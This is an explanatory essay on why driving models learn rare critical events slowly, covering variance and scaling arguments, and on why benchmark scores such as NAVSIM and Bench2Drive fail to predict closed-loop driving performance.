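At each step of training, an algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes, for each one, which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. It averages these changes over the batch and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. The average is an estimate of the gradient, which gives the best direction for everything the car might meet. The more these estimates vary between batches, the longer training takes.

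Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, worked out how rare events affect the estimate. *Nature Communications* published a shorter version in 2024. They divide all situations into ordinary events $A$ and critical events $B$, and write $\rho$ for the share that is critical. Let $Y$ be the correction that one example gives to one parameter, and let $\mathbb{I}_B$ equal 1 for a critical event and 0 for an ordinary one. Their premise is that the corrections from ordinary events average out to zero, so that only critical events contain useful information. There are then two ways to estimate the gradient $\mu$ from $n$ examples:

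$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

The first uses every example, and the second replaces the corrections from ordinary events with zero. Both are right on average. The theorem compares how much they vary, assuming that the squared size of a correction is independent of whether the event is critical, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbb{I}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. Under that assumption,

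$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

The variance of a single term in the second estimate is $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2$. Because $\rho$ is no greater than 1, this is at most $\rho\,(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2)$, which is $\rho$ times the variance of a single term in the first. If one event in a million is critical, the first estimate, which uses all the data, has at least a million times the variance of the second.

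Suppose one in 10,000 approaches to a crossing is critical, and each critical approach pushes some model parameter up by 1 during training. Every ordinary approach pushes it up or down by 1, with equal chance. In a batch of 10,000 approaches, the single critical one contributes a push of 1, while the ordinary ones typically add up to about 100 in one direction or the other. Only after about 100 million approaches do the critical pushes total 10,000, about as much as the random pushes typically add up to by then. If the algorithm ignored ordinary approaches, the first critical one would move the parameter the right way. So if a fraction $\rho$ of approaches is critical, it takes about $1/\rho$ examples to meet a critical one, but about $1/\rho^2$ for its effect to stand out from the noise.

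Rarity makes critical events hard to learn from, however many kinds there are. Liu and Feng therefore argue that the problem doesn't depend on whether the distribution has a long tail. Even in Koopman's world with only 100 kinds of surprise, each kind would be hard to learn from. The problem also grows as the car improves, since a safer car has fewer critical events to learn from.

Developers can train models only on critical events or give those events more weight, but the imbalance may be too large for this to work. Liu and Feng report that methods for rebalancing training data usually cope when common classes outnumber rare ones by less than 1,000 to 1, while for safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The imbalance is even greater for failures that require several mistakes in a row. Misclassifying an object in one camera frame may do no harm, but a run of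 such errors can cause a crash, and these runs are far rarer than single errors.

Someone also has to decide which events are critical, and crashes alone are not enough. To lower the crash rate, the model needs examples in which the car got into trouble and escaped as well as examples in which it crashed. In the example of the woman at the crossing, a recording of a collision shows that braking late was bad, but a near miss shows what braking would have been early enough. Liu and Feng describe these outcomes as penalties and rewards, and say the gradient is accurate only if the critical set contains both. Treating near misses as ordinary events would contradict the premise that ordinary events contain nothing useful. Not every second of a crash recording belongs in the critical set either, since the part before anyone does anything dangerous may be as uninformative as any other drive.

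The theorem has a weakness when applied to a model learning to drive, because its two conditions tend to hold at different times. All events could plausibly produce corrections of similar size at the start of training, when the parameters are random, as Liu and Feng point out. But an untrained model still has to learn ordinary driving, so the ordinary corrections do not average out to zero at that stage. They do later, but by then they should be small and add little noise. If critical events accounted for half of the average squared correction, the same proof would guarantee a factor of only two.

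Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly. Their argument fits better in the case they had in mind, where a network learns to control the vehicles around a car under test so as to challenge it, and learns nothing from ordinary traffic. For the argument to apply to a model that learns to drive, there has to be a reason why ordinary scenes would keep producing large corrections after the model has mastered them.

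### Ordinary scenes with two right answers

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), published in May 2026 by Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives one reason why models learn rare situations slowly. Its argument starts from a point Guan and colleagues also stress, that a recording holds only one of several safe choices. Suppose half of all drivers go round a parked van at once and the other half let an oncoming car through first. The best a network can do is give each choice a probability of 50 percent, and even then every example produces a correction towards going or waiting. These corrections cancel out on average, but they never get smaller.

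Researchers constructed an artificial learning problem to calculate the effect. In 90 percent of examples, the input belongs to one common type and has two equally correct labels. The other 10 percent are divided among many rare types, each with a single correct label. A network with one hidden layer learns from one example at a time.

Take a rare type that appears with probability $p$. After $T$ training steps the network has received about $pT$ examples of it, and since its label never changes, all the corrections point the same way. The signal therefore grows in proportion to $pT$. The corrections from common examples point in random directions, so their total grows like the distance covered by a person who takes each step at random, which is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Only part of this noise matters. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, a random correction has a component of about $1/\sqrt{d}$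 along the one direction that the rare type depends on. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network learns the rare type reliably only once this ratio reaches some constant, which we can take to be about 1. That requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

If $d$ is 1,000 and a scene occurs once in a million examples, the network needs about a billion examples, including about 1,000 of the scene. If the scene occurs once in ten million examples, the network needs 100 billion, including 10,000 of the scene. A scene that is ten times rarer therefore requires a hundred times as much data and ten times as many examples of the scene itself. For scenes more common than one in $d$, the formula gives less than one appearance, so this kind of noise does not slow learning.

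This is the same $1/p^2$ as in the example of the 10,000 approaches. Scenes with several right answers would explain how ordinary driving can still drown out critical events late in training, when Liu and Feng's premise is most plausible.

### From one rare scene to the whole tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then ask how quickly the total error falls when there are many rare types. They assume the types follow Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word frequencies, in which the $i$-th most common type has probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ greater than 1. A smaller $\beta$ gives a heavier tail.

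Suppose the network has learned every type more common than number $i$ and none of the rest. Its error $\varepsilon$ is the combined probability of the types it has not learned, which is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$. Solving for $i$ and substituting gives the probability of the type at the boundary:

$$p_i \propto \varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$$

Putting this into the requirement for $T$ gives

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$$

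for a fixed $d$. With $\beta = 2$, which they call a moderate tail like that of natural language, the error falls as $T^{-1/4}$, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. With $\beta = 1.25$ it falls as $T^{-0.1}$, and the same improvement takes ten billion times as much.

Noise is responsible for only half of this slowness. If there were no noise and the network learned each type from its first example, it would need $T$ of about $1/p$ instead of $1/(d\,p^2)$, and the error would fall as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, which is $T^{-0.2}$ for the heavier tail. Reducing the error tenfold would still take 100,000 times as much data, because the remaining types are so rare that the car takes a long time to meet them. Better training methods could remove the noise, but they would not make the car meet these types any sooner.

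### How far to trust the derivation

The derivation is a scaling argument about an artificial problem, and it leads up to a link to Mobileye's own workaround. Neither fact makes it wrong, but several aspects of the way it is set up bias it towards a pessimistic answer.

The most important assumption is that nothing the network learns about one rare type helps with another. The labels of the rare types can be arbitrary, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest choosing them at random, so the network can only memorise them one by one. This assumes that one fix never solves a whole group of related rare situations, which is far from certain on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks would do even worse than their simple one because noise would build up from layer to layer. But deep networks also share what they learn between situations, which tends to improve their performance.

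The derivation also has a gap in its treatment of noise, which it lets accumulate over all $T$ steps. In the solution that the network is supposed to reach, the neurons for rare types switch off whenever a common example comes in. Neurons of this kind aren't updated while they are off, so common examples would no longer add noise to them. The noise can build up while the neurons are still partly on for common scenes, as they would be early in training. How much of the $1/p^2$ remains depends on how long that stage lasts.

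The essay's main evidence from real systems is also wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that under the "Chinchilla law" for language models, error falls as $T^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 0.1. They calculate that with $\alpha$ at 0.1, reducing the error from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ would take $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as much data. The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models, including one called Chinchilla. They fitted the loss $L$ to the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) $D$:

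$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The exponent for data is 0.28, nearly three times the limit that Mobileye gives. The formula also has a floor of 1.69, which no amount of data removes, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Only the part of the loss above the floor can fall a hundredfold. Reducing the data term that much takes $100^{1/0.28}$, or about 14 million, times as much text, which is still enormous but about seven trillion times less than $10^{20}$.

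The exact exponents are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the result and found that the published formula fit the reconstructed data poorly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to another collection of text and got about 0.353 for both exponents, even further from 0.1. Mobileye's figure may come from an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues, which found exponents of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But that study fitted the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which gives a smaller exponent for the same measurements.

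| Fit | What shrinks | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye's version of Chinchilla | error | 0.1 | 1,000 times | $10^{20}$ times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | whole loss | 0.095 | 1,500 times | $10^{21}$ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | data term above the floor | 0.28 | 12 times | 14 million times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | data term above the floor | 0.353 | 7 times | 470,000 times |

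The correct figure fits the derivation better than the wrong one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula predicts an exponent of 0.25 with $\beta = 2$, the value they give for natural language, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28. But one match is weak evidence, since other theories also predict slow learning. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two words fades with distance, and how much easier the next word is to guess with more context. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched measurements on two collections of text.

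### What happens when driving models get more data

Several companies have directly measured how quickly driving models learn, which studies of language models can't settle. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received the road layout, the traffic lights, and five seconds of positions and speeds, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. The loss fell as computing power increased, following a power law that flattened towards a floor.

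Their best-known exponents describe how the best model size and number of training examples grow with computing power $C$, as $C^{0.63}$ and $C^{0.44}$ respectively. A company with ten times the computing power should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents measure something different from Mobileye's $T^{-0.1}$, so they neither confirm nor refute it. A more relevant finding is that the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computing power, and so needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most of the recordings show cars doing uninteresting things such as going straight, so models need more data to capture less common kinds of driving.

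Baniodeh and colleagues also tested the models in closed-loop simulation, on scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied, and the number of failures fell as computing power increased. This is good evidence that larger models trained on more data drive better, but it doesn't show how quickly they learn rare situations. The loss was broken down by type of road user, such as pedestrians and cyclists, but not by how rare the situation was. Failures in the simulator included collisions, but also cases where the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their experiments covered too small a range of computing power to establish a power law for failures.

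*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating common from uncommon driving. The NVIDIA team trained end-to-end models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings and measured the distance between the planned and recorded positions after three seconds. Error fell more slowly for lane changes, which made up only 3 percent of the data, than for staying in a lane. In both cases, the part of the error above the floor fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.348 for lane changes and 0.413 for staying in a lane. Turns followed a different curve, which began to level off at the largest amounts of data.

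These exponents are much better than 0.1, but the floors are high. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the overall error by 1 percent from the 8,192-hour result would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and that a 5 percent reduction would take 273,000. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7 percent. The floor depends on the model as well as the data, though. A larger image-processing network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192.

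The clearest evidence on uncommon situations comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study by the carmaker Li Auto and its academic partners. The team collected 4 million short recordings and sorted them into 23 types of scenario. Across all types, the average distance between planned and recorded paths was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.188, so halving that distance takes about 40 times as much data. The team then added examples of two types that the model handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Doubling the examples of a type reduced its error by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8 to 32.9 percent.

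According to the overall curve, doubling the entire data set would reduce the average error by about 12 percent. Engineers could get roughly the same improvement on a difficult scenario type by adding several hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings. This weakens the most pessimistic reading of Mobileye's argument, which is about collecting more data of the usual mixture. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn only against naively collecting more data, and Mobileye's remedy includes generating rare scenarios for training. But a scenario type with hundreds of recordings in a company's archive is far more common than one that occurs once in a million examples.

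Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) choose data in this way in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They divide the available data into groups, estimate how much more data from each group would improve each driving score, and repeatedly add whatever helps most. Their method outperformed other selection methods while using up to 80 percent less data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) separately studies how predicting other road users and planning the car's own path improve with more data. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of models that generate driving video, the loss again follows a power law with a floor.

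As of 2026, Waymo says its larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. But it also says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and it relies on simulation for some of the rarest.

### What an average hides

All these curves show averages, and an average can improve while a model keeps failing in the same rare situation every time. Naumann and colleagues saw a milder case, in which the average hid the benefit of giving their model two extra cameras, facing left and right. In a test with 512 hours of data, the error for turns and lane changes fell by 4 to 5 percent. The overall error hardly changed, because 91.8 percent of the data consisted of staying in a lane, where the extra cameras made no difference.

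A very rare situation barely changes the average error. Suppose that once in a million examples, the woman at the crossing steps out and the recorded driver brakes, but the model always plans to continue at 50 km/h. After three seconds of comfortable braking, the recorded car is 13.5 metres behind the planned position. Averaged over a million examples, this adds about a hundredth of a millimetre to the error. The NVIDIA model trained on 8,192 hours had an average error of 91 centimetres, so a 1 percent improvement in everyday driving would reduce it by about 9 millimetres, nearly 700 times as much. Engineers who chose between two models by average error would therefore prefer the one that follows its lane slightly better, even if it hits the woman every time.

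The losses used in imitation learning measure how far the model departs from the recording, not what happens to the pedestrian. If they reflected the harm, an average could still reveal the failure. Waymo's study used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded movement. If a model gives the driver's braking a one-in-a-thousand chance, its loss for that prediction is about 7, and at one in a million the loss is still only about 14. Training therefore corrects the mistake only weakly, even before noise from other scenes obscures the correction.

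An average failure rate also doesn't show whether a failure is reproducible. One model might fail every time in a single situation that occurs once in a million approaches to a crossing. Another might have a thousand weak spots, each as rare as the first model's, and fail in each of them one time in a thousand. Both fail once in a million approaches on average. If engineers re-create the first model's bad situation on a test track, the car will fail on every run, so they can check whether a fix works in an afternoon. They could re-create any one of the second model's situations a hundred times and probably see nothing wrong. On the road, however, the first model is more dangerous once somebody has found its weakness, because that person can make any car with the same software fail at will.

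## Why do high benchmark scores not carry over to the road?

Researchers compare driving models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of driving situations with a rule for scoring what a model does. On some of these, the best models now do about as well as people. On NAVSIM, where developers compare most end-to-end models, a replay of the recorded human drives scores 94.6 out of 100 and a model called DrivoR scores 93.7. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested DrivoR by having it drive through ordinary junctions in three photorealistic simulators, where it completed 13, 38 and 54 percent of the turns.

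High benchmark scores don't carry over to the road because of what the benchmarks leave out, which differs from one benchmark to the next. Rare events can't explain the gap, since turning at a junction is among the most common things a car does.

### Driving without looking

nuScenes is a collection of recorded drives that its makers intended mainly for testing perception. Researchers later used it to test planners as well, usually by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one over the next few seconds. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues questioned this practice with AD-MLP, a small network that planned without camera images. Li and colleagues followed in 2024 with *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a simple network that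 received only the car's speed and acceleration could match the best published results on nuScenes.

A blind network, one with no camera input, can score well because in most recorded driving the car simply keeps going as it was. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a straight road will be about 42 metres further along in three seconds, which can be predicted without a camera. The network goes wrong only when the driver reacts to something, and those moments are too rare to affect its average score much.

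The same trick can ruin a model that does have cameras. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer instead of on whatever makes the answer right. *AutoE2E* (2026) tested an end-to-end model for an open-source driving system in five simulated scenes. The model hit nothing, but in four scenes it left the road within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking over. The paper attributes the failure to the model's record of how fast the car had recently been turning. A slight turn led the model to plan more turning, which then entered the record. With that record blanked out in a replay of the original recordings, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight.

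Even a closed-loop test can be easy if little happens in it. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that a model without cameras scored 32.2 percent on part of HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that re-creates real recordings, while the camera-based DrivoR scored 36.4 percent. The paper notes that the scores are this close where the car has limited interaction with moving traffic.

One remedy is to test on difficult scenes. Xu and colleagues built WOD-E2E using the search and human review that kept about one mile in 3,000. They set aside 1,505 of its 4,021 driving segments for testing, including some from cities absent from the training data. When they had a large language model rate how unusual the scenes in several datasets were, WOD-E2E scored highest. But difficult scenes make another weakness of nuScenes worse, because there is often more than one reasonable way to respond to an emergency.

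### One recording, one right answer

Suppose a mattress lies in the middle of a wide lane. Half of all drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half pass it 1.5 metres to the right. A model that always plans to go left will match the recorded driver half the time and be 3 metres off the other half, so its average error is 1.5 metres. A model that plans to drive straight over the mattress is always 1.5 metres off. The model that hits the mattress therefore has the same average error as the other and a lower average squared error, 2.25 square metres compared with 4.5.

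Wang and colleagues compared distance error with closed-loop results for seven models and found no significant correlation. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score. The model that drove best had the fourth-smallest error.

For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues replaced the single recorded path with three paths that trained reviewers had rated from 0 to 10. The reviewers started each path at 10. They took off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving, with further deductions for combined faults. At least one path in every scene had to be acceptable. The resulting Rater Feedback Score depends on how close the model's plan comes to a rated path, three and five seconds ahead:

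$$s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right\}}$$

Here $s_{\text{rater}}$ is the reviewers' rating of the path, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the lengthways and sideways distances between the model's plan and that path, and each $\tau$ is the distance allowed in that direction. At 50 km/h, three seconds ahead, the plan may differ by up to 4 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways. A plan within both limits gets the full rating. Beyond them the score falls quickly, to about 63 percent of the rating at 1.2 metres sideways. The final score is the model's best result among the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

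Xu and colleagues (2025) reported leaderboard results in which the model Poutine ranked first with a score of 7.986. The other five models they described scored between 7.543 and 7.779. Across 19 submissions, distance error was only mildly related to these scores. One entry with an excellent distance error had one of the lowest scores, so the choice of measure changes which model ranks first.

The minimum score of 4 makes results look better than they are. If the woman at the crossing steps out and the model plans to continue at full speed, it still scores 4. An average of 8 could come from excellent plans in two thirds of the scenes and terrible ones in the rest. Poutine's developers also used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in the last stage of training. Xu and colleagues consider this a success for that kind of training, but a high score then partly reflects how well a model has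 learned the scoring rule. The test is still open-loop, so it doesn't show what would have happened after the first five seconds.

### Traffic that doesn't react

NAVSIM improved on nuScenes in a different way, by simulating each plan for four seconds and checking it against rules. Its original score is

$$NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

where $NC$ stands for causing no collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping enough time before a possible collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, leaving the road reduces the score for that scene to zero, however comfortable the ride. The main test set has 12,146 scenes, as *DriveReferee* (2026) describes, and all the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

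Replayed traffic is a poor test of both bold and timid driving. Suppose the ego vehicle plans to merge in front of a van. A real van driver would probably ease off, but the replayed van holds its recorded speed, so a reasonable merge can look dangerous. A car that brakes for everybody, meanwhile, faces no consequences, because recorded drivers can't learn to cut in ahead of it. NAVSIM therefore omits strategic and malicious behaviour altogether.

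Simulators can restore some of this. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from NAVSIM in closed loop with two kinds of simulated traffic. In one, the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car at a safe distance from whatever is ahead. In the other, some vehicles were designed to create dangerous situations. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with how well it drives.

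| Model | Score in rule-following traffic | Score in hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 | 38.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 | 28.2 |

Hostile traffic lowered every score by 4 to 8 points, far less than the 40 to 68 points the models had already lost among vehicles that kept their distance. These models, at least, have more trouble with basic driving than with hostile traffic.

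The other vehicles in a test can also largely determine the score. In HUGSIM, the test designers inserted vehicles into 81 percent of the scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of these vehicles steers towards the vehicle being tested. Gao and colleagues found that a replay of the original human drives scored 0.88 out of 1 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them. A replay can't react to vehicles that were absent from the original drive, so the lower score doesn't show that the humans drove badly.

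Simulated road users that follow a formula or a collision course do not behave like people with somewhere to go. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SemanticPlan, a benchmark meant to include such people. It adds characters to scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with its own closed-loop test for planners. A model that handles both language and images controls each character according to written instructions, such as for a group of pedestrians to dash across the road to catch a bus. Every two seconds, the model receives a description and a picture of the surroundings and selects the character's next action. The benchmark has more than 230 scenes of over 50 types.

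Gu and colleagues tested eight planners on the scenes most likely to lead to collisions. The planners had not trained on these scenes, but they received the true positions of nearby people and vehicles, so perception errors could not have lowered their scores. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Approach | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Hybrid | rules and learning | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
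| PDM Closed | rules | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | learning | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| IDM | rules | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| PlanTF | learning | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Diffusion Planner | learning | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |
| GC-PGP | learning | 0.604 | 0.432 | 0.258 |
| UrbanDriver | learning | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

Diffusion Planner made the most progress but was one of the least safe planners. The two PDM planners, which rely wholly or partly on hand-written rules, did best.

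These results are weaker evidence about interaction than the design suggests. Running the characters live is slow, so Gu and colleagues generated their movements in advance and replayed them for every planner. As a result, pedestrians in this part of the test react to the ego vehicle no more than those in NAVSIM do. The characters respond live only in a smaller test of social judgement, which includes decisions such as whether to honk and whether to obey a police officer. That test took 15.1 hours to run instead of 1.5. The plain IDM planner scored 0.353 on it, and adding a language model to make these decisions raised the score to 0.389. When Gu and colleagues let the language model order stops, the car committed far fewer offences but made so little progress that its score fell to 0.309.

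The simulated pedestrians aren't quite realistic either. They moved at about 2 metres per second, twice as fast as those in nuPlan's recordings, perhaps because many of them were hurrying to catch a bus. In a check on ten types of scene, the characters followed their instructions 89 percent of the time.

### An exam with familiar questions

Much closed-loop research uses CARLA, a simulator with video-game-like graphics. The most common test in it is Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes covering 44 types of scenario. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Its success rate is the share of routes completed without any offence. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 90.58 and a success rate of 76.2 percent, the best of the methods it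 compares.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out that developers usually test models on the same types of scenario they used for training. A model might succeed because it has learned to handle obstacles in general, or because it has learned how to respond to the traffic cones in the CARLA simulator. To tell these apart, they built 100 pairs of routes, released in April 2026. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes one thing about it. The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario.

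They tested seven learned models three times each. All seven did worse on the altered routes, and their success rates fell by 22.8 percent on average. This is a relative figure. The most successful model on the altered routes, TransFuser++, went from completing 78.5 percent of the routes cleanly to completing 61.1 percent. To combine the two measures, Gerstenecker and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate. For the four strongest models, the size of the fall depended on what had changed:

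| What the altered route tests | Example | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that training rarely included | lorries block the whole road | −53.6% |
| Steering round something unfamiliar | a car has parked at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| Slowing for something unfamiliar | a deer crosses instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | a building site occupies the next lane | small |

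The models were quite good at slowing down for new things. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often braked for animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, but were more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles. The models did much worse when the right response was unfamiliar. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided with them in 87 percent of runs. SimLingo can describe its actions in words, and it often described itself as following a car or a cyclist.

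Some failures show which shortcut a model had learned. PlanT 2.0's combined score on roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. TransFuser++ failed every time when they removed the sign instead. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, and all four models went from nearly perfect scores to zero. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though it has lidar, which a printed picture doesn't affect. It had not been trained to stop for a solid object across the whole road.

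This suggests that better sensors would solve only part of the problem. PlanT 2.0 is clearer evidence because it has no sensors. The simulator gives it the exact position of every object, yet its combined score fell by 25 percent, more than any other model's, because it had not learned how to respond to the obstacles.

A program of hand-written rules with the same privileged information lost only 1.7 percent. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program to handle these particular scenes, in order to prove that the scenes were solvable. The learned models had no such preparation, so the result does not show that rules cope better with surprises.

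A few of the failures count as failures only under CARLA's scoring rules. With snow or stickers on stop signs, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign offences rose from 6 to 33 percent, but it had detected the signs and stopped, just too far from the line for CARLA to count it. CARLA's images are also only roughly realistic, and its designers configure the traffic by hand, which *DriveE2E* criticises because the result may not match real conditions. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to real roads. They argue that a model should at least be robust in a simulator before anyone trusts it outside one. That seems right, although a model trained on real roads might fail in CARLA merely because the graphics differ from its training data.

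Their results are therefore better evidence of how imitation learning fails than of how often it would fail on a street. That rate depends on how often something like one of their 17 classes occurs there.

### Small errors that grow

None of this explains why DrivoR can't turn left. Gao and colleagues used ordinary junctions, and only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles that were the model's fault. Usually the car left the road or hit something beside it.

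Their benchmark contains 269 turns from three simulators, and they tested six published models. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and their plans succeeded on 86 to 95 percent of NAVSIM's own turns. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same four completed between 9 and 68 percent of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator. Replays of the human drives completed 88 to 100 percent.

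A NAVSIM plan starts from where a human driver had put the car. The test's second version adds another starting point four seconds later, but the images come from near the human driver's position, so the model never has to deal with the results of its own plan, as it continually does in closed loop.

Errors of direction matter most because they carry the car further off course as it drives. A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side. If it points 4 degrees off course and doesn't correct, it crosses the line after about 11.5 metres. A car that starts 5 centimetres too far left but points the right way stays 5 centimetres off.

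Gao and colleagues confirmed this by altering the simulations. In turns that three models had completed, they moved the car 5 centimetres sideways at the entrance to the junction, and only 1 of 176 runs failed. When they instead rotated the car by 4 degrees, between a fifth and a third of the turns failed, but only for rotations towards one side, which differed between models. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's current error in direction, usually less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, compared with 3 when they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction.

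The same models correct such errors well enough on a straight road, but not sharply enough in a bend. In one simulator, three of the published models completed 87 to 91 percent of the straight stretches but only 33 to 41 percent of equally long turns. Gao and colleagues did not find out why.

Errors have more time to grow in longer tests. Zhao and colleagues found that the link between open-loop and closed-loop scores weakened sharply once a simulation ran past the few seconds that the models plan ahead. They attribute part of the gap to a change in how the images look, which they could largely correct. The part that is harder to correct comes from training, which rewards a model for matching one fixed path but not for what happens when it has to plan again partway along.

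But some of this is easy to fix without changing the models' training. Zhao and colleagues changed how the system chose among each model's candidate paths, and had it keep an earlier plan unless a new one was clearly better. With these changes and a correction for the images, RAP's score in rule-following traffic rose from 60.0 to 79.1. Apparently, the model had already been generating better paths than the ones the system selected.

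The largest drop is on Longest6 v2, a CARLA test with long routes. Ling and colleagues list three models with driving scores of 84 to 87 on Bench2Drive and only 7 to 23 on Longest6 v2. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method, because a long route leaves room for more offences and the penalties multiply. Three collisions with vehicles on an otherwise complete route reduce the score to $100 \times 0.6^3$, or about 22 points. A drop from 85 to 22 therefore doesn't mean that the model drives only a quarter as well, but it does show that driving that earns 85 points on a route of a few hundred metres isn't good enough for crossing a town.

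### Are benchmarks only for ranking?

Benchmark designers can reasonably reply that they build benchmarks to compare methods, and that a test can rank methods correctly without predicting how well any of them would do on a road. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, not final evidence of driving quality, and Guan and colleagues call NAVSIM scores "proxy evidence". Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, who developed NAVSIM's second version, write in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that open-loop measures generally overlook compounding errors.

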